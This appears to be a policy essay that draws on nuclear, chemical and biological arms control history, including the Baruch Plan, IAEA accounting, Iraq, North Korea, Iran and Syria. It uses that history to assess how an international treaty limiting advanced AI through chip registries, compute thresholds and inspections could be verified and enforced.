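| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | All national nuclear weapons | An international authority, which would also run the dangerous plants | The UN Security Council, with no veto | Punishments fixed in advance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons for all members except five | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The IAEA's board of 35 governments | A report to the Security Council |
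| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making or keeping germ and toxin weapons | Nobody | Members can complain to the Security Council | An investigation, if the Council agrees |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The OPCW's member governments | Loss of membership rights, or a report to the Security Council |

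None of the four leaves the main decision to a court.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

The American proposal began when the State Department asked five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors, and unanimously decided that it would fail. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so a government could do most of the work legally and then break its word. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and they doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind and would not know to look for new types of factory.

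The consultants found an alternative in the physics of uranium. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so everyone who wants a bomb has to start with it. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had worked as well, a situation Bostrom later imagined.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after two of the officials in charge, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

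The Authority would have had almost no military force of its own. The consultants thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have similar plants and could respond. Even this plan, the closest states have come to proposing supranational ownership of a dangerous technology, relied on states to do any fighting.

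### Baruch's punishments and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch revised it to leave more of the mining to private companies and to add penalties. In the speech that the Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

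The public argument over the Baruch Plan was mostly about the veto, but the veto probably mattered less than the order of the steps. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch wanted uranium supplies surveyed at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. The United States could therefore learn where the Soviet mines were and then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret uranium supplies and its secret scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

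Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed before anyone could be sure what the Soviet Union was building. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet position shifted a little over the following months. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, although he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. But these bodies would have worked within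 the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Was there a missed chance?

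Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have worked. In the 1996 essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, James Chace argued that the two countries might well have checked the spread of nuclear weapons if Washington had followed the cooperative approach that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Dean Acheson favoured just after Hiroshima. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are much more doubtful. According to a Times Higher Education review, their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* shows that the obstacles were enormous but stops short of calling failure inevitable.

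Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about AI, think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb because their army was shrinking and the Soviet army was still large. They also expected their monopoly to last for years, so they were not very afraid of an arms race. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

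Better diplomacy might have eased some of this, but inspection was a harder problem to solve. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have found the targets for an American attack. If, for example, the United States would not disarm unless inspectors could visit 80 percent of Soviet industrial sites, and the Soviet Union thought it unsafe to open more than 40 percent, no level of access would satisfy both. The Soviet fear was reasonable, since several American generals favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

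Chace needs to explain why Stalin would have given up his own bomb. A fairer order of steps would have met one Soviet objection, but Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors and wanted the weapon. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Such a late recollection is weak evidence, but the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb is much stronger evidence. Still, this was a single episode that depended heavily on one man. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

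Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. The usual view is that he wanted an agreement, but only on American terms. Shane Maddock thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could use nuclear power. These members had to let the IAEA, which governments had founded in 1957, check their nuclear material.

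The IAEA's system is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues rejected, in which governments own the plants and outsiders inspect them. A few hundred inspectors can manage the work because the IAEA relies on each government's own records of its nuclear material. Inspectors check these records by weighing and sampling the material, and they leave cameras and tamper-proof seals behind.

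The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 109 kg at the end, 1 kg is missing. It may have been stolen, but plutonium also sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so 1 kg would not be alarming by itself.

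Accounting becomes much less useful at large plants. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error in the yearly balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. For inspectors to catch a diversion 95 percent of the time, with false alarms no more than 5 percent of the time, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or 264 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would lower this threshold to about 22 kg, but a thief could take slightly less than that each month. The cameras and seals therefore matter as much as the weighing.

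All of this applies only to material that inspectors know about.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, hid a bomb programme from the IAEA in the 1980s. Inspectors visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year while scientists worked on the bomb elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. One of their methods for enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had largely abandoned after the Second World War and which few outsiders expected anyone to revive.

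Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they found and dismantled most of the programme within a few years. The IAEA also drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. Countries can choose whether to accept it, and most have.

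The inspectors were right about Iraq the next time, but their findings did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and also found no evidence of one.

In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors detected the breach early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples showed it had done so several times. It refused to let inspectors examine two waste sites, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea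 then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

About 13 years passed between the first solid evidence of North Korea's weapons programme and its first nuclear test in 2006, but early detection achieved little because other governments were unwilling to impose a penalty in time. The United States considered bombing the North's reactor in 1994, but a war could have destroyed much of Seoul, the South Korean capital. China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, when North Korea already had a nuclear weapon. By most estimates, it now has around fifty warheads.

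### Iran from the 2015 deal to the loss of access

Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and later secretly built enrichment facilities, which an exile group exposed in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to keep only 300 kg of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and to accept unusually close inspection. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

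Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites too. Both countries began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that this second war also damaged nuclear facilities.

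The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, but they also left the IAEA unable to check the country's enriched uranium. The Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg. About 265 kg of this is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten, and more than nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done.

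Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025. They also do not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, which they were due to visit for the first time on the day the strikes began.

In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said this criticism reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

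Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, says that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access, and he is probably right, because the inspection agreement makes no exception for countries under threat. But Iran has the same worry about inspections that Stalin had. It fears that if inspectors find its uranium, the location will reach governments that have already bombed the country twice. The United States has added to this fear by offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme.

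It is too early to tell whether the strikes on Iran reduced the danger. They delayed large-scale enrichment, but they may have increased Iran's desire for a bomb, and they made a small secret programme harder to detect. Other governments may also notice that nobody has bombed the reactor in North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Of the roughly 190 countries that have joined, only North Korea later built its first bomb.

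Nuclear weapons have spread much less than Kennedy feared, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the only reason. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty's good record partly reflects who signed. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard to stop their programmes. Bombs are also expensive, and most countries have no enemy that would make one worth the cost. Kennedy was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent, so his figure is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty.

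The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped indirectly. A government unsure whether its neighbour is building a bomb can check the inspectors' findings instead of starting its own weapons programme as a precaution. Reactor suppliers can also require inspections as a condition of sale. Nobody knows how many bombs this prevented.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done less to disarm the five nuclear powers it recognises. The world's warheads have fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but the biggest cuts came through deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. The last arms control treaty between the two, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia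 suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned down an extension and called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. That promise depends only on reciprocity. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check.

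### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and applies the same rules to all its members, none of which may keep chemical weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of them, mostly Russian and American. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction. It finished in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, when the United States destroyed its last declared munitions. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared stock of weapons under international supervision.

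Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. That requires 31 governments, whereas a single permanent member can veto action in the Security Council.

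No government has requested a challenge inspection. A government that did might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand to be inspected in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but its effect is hard to measure because governments are reluctant to use it.

Syria put the Chemical Weapons Convention under the most pressure. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal instead. Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, nearly all of which had left the country by the following summer.

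Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. Government forces kept using chlorine, which is easy to obtain because industry needs it, and in 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members got around this in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

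None of this removed Syria's remaining chemical weapons. The best opportunity to do so came when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. The inspectors suspect that there are more than 100 sites to check, whereas Assad's government had declared 27.

### A biological ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, make or keep germ weapons, but it created no body to check that they comply. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because President Richard Nixon's advisers saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and may spread to the attacker's side.

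The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories founded in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It produced anthrax by the tonne and included work on smallpox and plague. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections in both countries might have shown them that they were wrong.

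In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which gave other governments a strong clue to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, at first found their account plausible. After the Soviet collapse, he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told the British about Biopreparat, part of the weapons programme, in 1989, some fifteen years after Biopreparat began.

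Biological weapons would have been harder to inspect for than uranium. A few stolen bacteria can grow into kilograms within days, so inspectors could not rely on checking whether material was missing. The same tanks can make vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The argument that inspections would miss cheats is reasonable for small laboratories but less convincing for a programme the size of Biopreparat, which needed large factories and thousands of staff.

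### Why some controls worked better than others

| | Scarce, visible materials | Military value | Great-power agreement | Intrusive inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership, 1946 | Yes | Very high | No | Proposed | No treaty |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Very high | Often | Limited at first, wider after 1997 | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| American and Russian arsenals | Yes | Very high | At times | Until 2020 | Deep cuts, then no binding limits |
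| Chemical weapons | Partly | Fairly low | Usually, but not over Syria | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
| Biological weapons | No | Disputed | On paper | No | A huge secret programme |

Five cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, particularly because the factors overlap. For example, chemical weapons, unlike biological weapons, have inspectors, but chemical stocks are also bulkier and easier to find.

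Comparisons within a single country are more useful. Iraq had the same leader before and after 1991, but inspectors missed its nuclear weapons programme when they could visit only declared sites and dismantled it when they could go anywhere. This is good evidence for intrusive inspection, although Iraq had also just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. Few governments would accept such access voluntarily. Syria shows the effect of great-power agreement. Inspectors removed most of its chemical weapons material within a year while the United States and Russia cooperated. After that cooperation ended, investigators could do little more than identify who was responsible for chemical attacks.

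Military value explains much of what the great powers were willing to give up themselves. They destroyed their declared poison gas, which well-equipped troops can protect themselves against, and kept nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. This fits the argument by Downs and his co-authors that treaties are easiest to keep when they require little. The chemical convention is therefore a doubtful model for a technology that governments think could decide a war.

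All of these controls also depend on governments that keep records and guard their stockpiles, as the collapse of the Soviet Union showed. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with Soviet nuclear warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia over the next five years in return for money and security assurances. Working governments took over quickly enough to do this, and the United States paid much of the cost of securing the material.

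Some nuclear material has gone missing despite controls. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. He took a little at a time and stayed within the losses the institute's accounts allowed, so nobody there noticed. The police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him along with neighbours who had been stealing batteries.

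## Could limits on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

Inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce and hard to process. Advanced AI has a rough equivalent in the specialised chips for training large models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few companies can make them. Most detailed proposals for limiting AI therefore start with the chips.

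### Which institutions would judge or enforce?

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. The table pairs each function with a body that does similar work in another field.

| Function | Similar body | Would it judge or enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | No, it advises |
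| Building political consensus and setting norms | G7 | No, its norms are voluntary |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Rarely; governments apply the common rules themselves |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA | Yes, it inspects and reports breaches |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | No, it coordinates governments |
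| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No |
| Distributing benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Only by withholding benefits |

None of the seven is a court. Only an enforcement body would regularly inspect anyone and decide who had broken a rule, though a body that distributes benefits could use outcasting. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes a shorter list of four, including an expert commission to advise governments and an organisation to set safety standards.

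An advisory body may have to come first, because governments are unlikely to accept expensive limits before they agree on the danger. Reaching agreement could take a long time. Maas and Villalobos cite a critic who points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that scientists agree much less about some of AI's risks than about climate change.

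### A draft treaty against superintelligence

One of the most detailed plans for an enforcement body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building such a system with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. Many researchers think the danger is far smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They also wrote the full text of a treaty, which might have to last for decades.

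The United States and China would run the arrangement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could invite other countries to join. Either of the two could veto decisions by the technical body in charge of inspections. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of ordinary members, so the arrangement would be supranational for them, while the United States and China could still block amendments.

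The main limits apply to compute, the processing power used to train a model. The draft measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
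| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was only near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as guesses.

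Anyone who owns a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. The H100 is a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register every 90 days.

The number 16 follows from the compute limits. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model without registering, but training a forbidden one would take impractically long.

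Limits on chips would soon stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less compute. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on faster AI chips and on anything that would undermine verification. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. Each government would enforce the ban on its own territory.

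Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the whole Executive Council would have to consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but dropped one of its best features, that no single government can block an inspection. They expect the two powers to check on each other mainly through their own intelligence services, and every member would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites.

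### What happens after a breach

The draft sets out a sequence of responses:

1. A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council examines the evidence and can approve an inspection.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, or call for sanctions.
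4. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying them by military force.

In an emergency, a government may skip the earlier steps and attack without the council's permission. It must have credible evidence, explain its action publicly, and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack only after the damage is done, which makes this close to the self-help that Kelsen called primitive.

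Countries that stay out of the draft treaty could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, though they could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. The ozone treaty used similar trade limits to attract members. The draft goes much further, because members could use force against a country that never agreed to the ban. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. It could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

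The clause on force covers "other actors" as well as states. If a government collapsed and an armed group took over a data centre, members could attack the site. They would have few other options, because the register, the research ban and the inspectors' right of entry all depend on a government able to enforce them.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its analysis on the rule that any computing capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. A treaty would fail if 99 data centres were monitored but an unmonitored hundredth could train a forbidden model. Applying the rule therefore requires tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and preventing misuse of the chips being monitored.

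New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Under the draft, any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

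Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with tax records, police and spies could do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

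Once inspectors know where a chip is, they need to know what it is being used for. They can station people and cameras in the building, measure its power use, and rerun some of the jobs that the operator has declared. Software can also help distinguish AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software was right 95 percent of the time in tests on ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to evade it. Even with honest operators, a 5 percent error rate on 10,000 harmless jobs would produce 500 false alarms.

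Some of the checking could eventually be built into the chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,500 km away. Such a system might cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A more ambitious design puts thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip. Each circuit counts down an allowance of computation and shuts off part of the chip unless a new licence arrives. Ten thousand of these circuits would use only about half a percent of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype.

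Ansari rated 20 such measures on a four-point scale, from usable now to speculative. The table combines the two least mature grades.

| Task | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Needs research, or only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Power monitoring, trade data | Chip registry, location checks by software | Tamper-resistant location checks in hardware |
| Checking use | Inspections, cloud companies' records, software for cooperative operators | Software that resists deception, identity checks on cloud customers | Meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained |
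| Limiting use | Export controls, cutting off cloud customers, reporting rules | Full control of chip factories, limits on cluster size | Off-switches in chips, remote disabling, joint approval by several governments |

Ansari concludes that the hardware a treaty most needs is also the least mature. Meters on chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. By then, the few companies that dominate chipmaking today may have more competitors, which would make it harder to require these meters everywhere.

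A treaty could begin without these devices, since physical inspection already works. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at first, and if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Shutting chips down is technically simple but could be extremely expensive for a country that depends on AI. Better hardware would mostly let more chips keep running under a treaty.

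The hardware also does not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari compares it to the IAEA's seals, which a government cannot break without leaving evidence. Making tampering detectable is easier than making it impossible, but it helps only if inspectors return in time and other governments are willing to act on what they find.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as facility size, at which a policy stops working. Satellite images and public records can be used to find most data centres with the power of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, but detection is less certain if someone is. Smaller sites are far more numerous and look more like ordinary commercial buildings, so detection quickly becomes harder as size decreases.

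They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two jobs, because chip factories are few and very large, and inspectors already know where the monitored chips are. Yet the eight proposals they compared, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, focus more on monitored chips than on hidden ones. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public satellite images, so it shows what outsiders can detect and may understate what intelligence agencies can.

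The breaking point matters because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a treaty bans any run of that size or larger. If better methods halve the requirement each year, then after n years it is

10²⁶ / 2ⁿ

After five years, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls to 10²⁶ / 32, or about 3 × 10²⁴. The treaty still bans the same large runs, but a legal run of this smaller size now produces the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the threshold to that size.

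Halving is slower than the recent trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. The next table shows both rates and the number of H100s needed to complete the run in 90 days at the speed the draft assumes.

| Years from now | Compute needed, halving each year | H100s for 90 days | Compute needed, falling to a third each year | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
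| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 410 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 54 |

Even at the slower rate, the site a developer needs drops below 10,000 H100s within five months. If the developer had to finish in 30 days, it would need three times as many chips, and the drop would take about two years. But a treaty that controlled only chips would eventually fail at either rate.

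A research ban is meant to slow this decline. If it reduced the yearly fall to 10 percent, the capability would still need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years. Chip controls can therefore last only if the research ban works, and research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help verify a research ban. Many already exist in other fields. Chemical weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff, and the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

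Another measure would let inspectors who suspected secret research apply for a search warrant from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to. The judge would decide whether the evidence justified a search, which would protect researchers from harassment and make it harder for a government to shield its own laboratories. Even with a warrant, the inspectors would still need that government to let them in.

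Other ideas are less developed. AI could screen a company's code for banned research and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that it checked all the code and that nobody could fool it. Scher also includes lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of researchers who matter in the thousands or tens of thousands. Most would probably obey a law that threatened them with prison, and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The people who remained might be unusually determined, or work for a government that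 wanted them to continue.

Some early experiments use too little compute to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers usually need bigger, more visible experiments to find out which are useful. Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch a serious programme than they are to catch a lone academic.

Automating AI research could undermine these arrangements. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. These systems would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them would raise fewer objections about rights. The 2025 draft concentrates on training because its authors judged that existing models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is less plausible now. If existing models can do the research,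 inspectors also have to check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

### Would governments agree?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, called control by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He expects many countries to refuse any ban while their adversaries keep advancing. He also doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons, because they need rare materials, while AI depends on code and on computers with many harmless uses. He thinks a ban would sacrifice useful inventions, including some that reduce other dangers, and could create hostility between nations. He would rely on constant communication between governments and on informal norms, while the United States kept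 up with its rivals.

Thierer's point about code is weaker for the largest models, because training them still takes thousands of chips from a few factories. The draft regulates those chips and leaves most software alone. But his objection will grow stronger if training keeps requiring less compute, because a growing number of ordinary computers could then be used for it. A treaty signed soon would be easier to verify than the same treaty signed ten years later.

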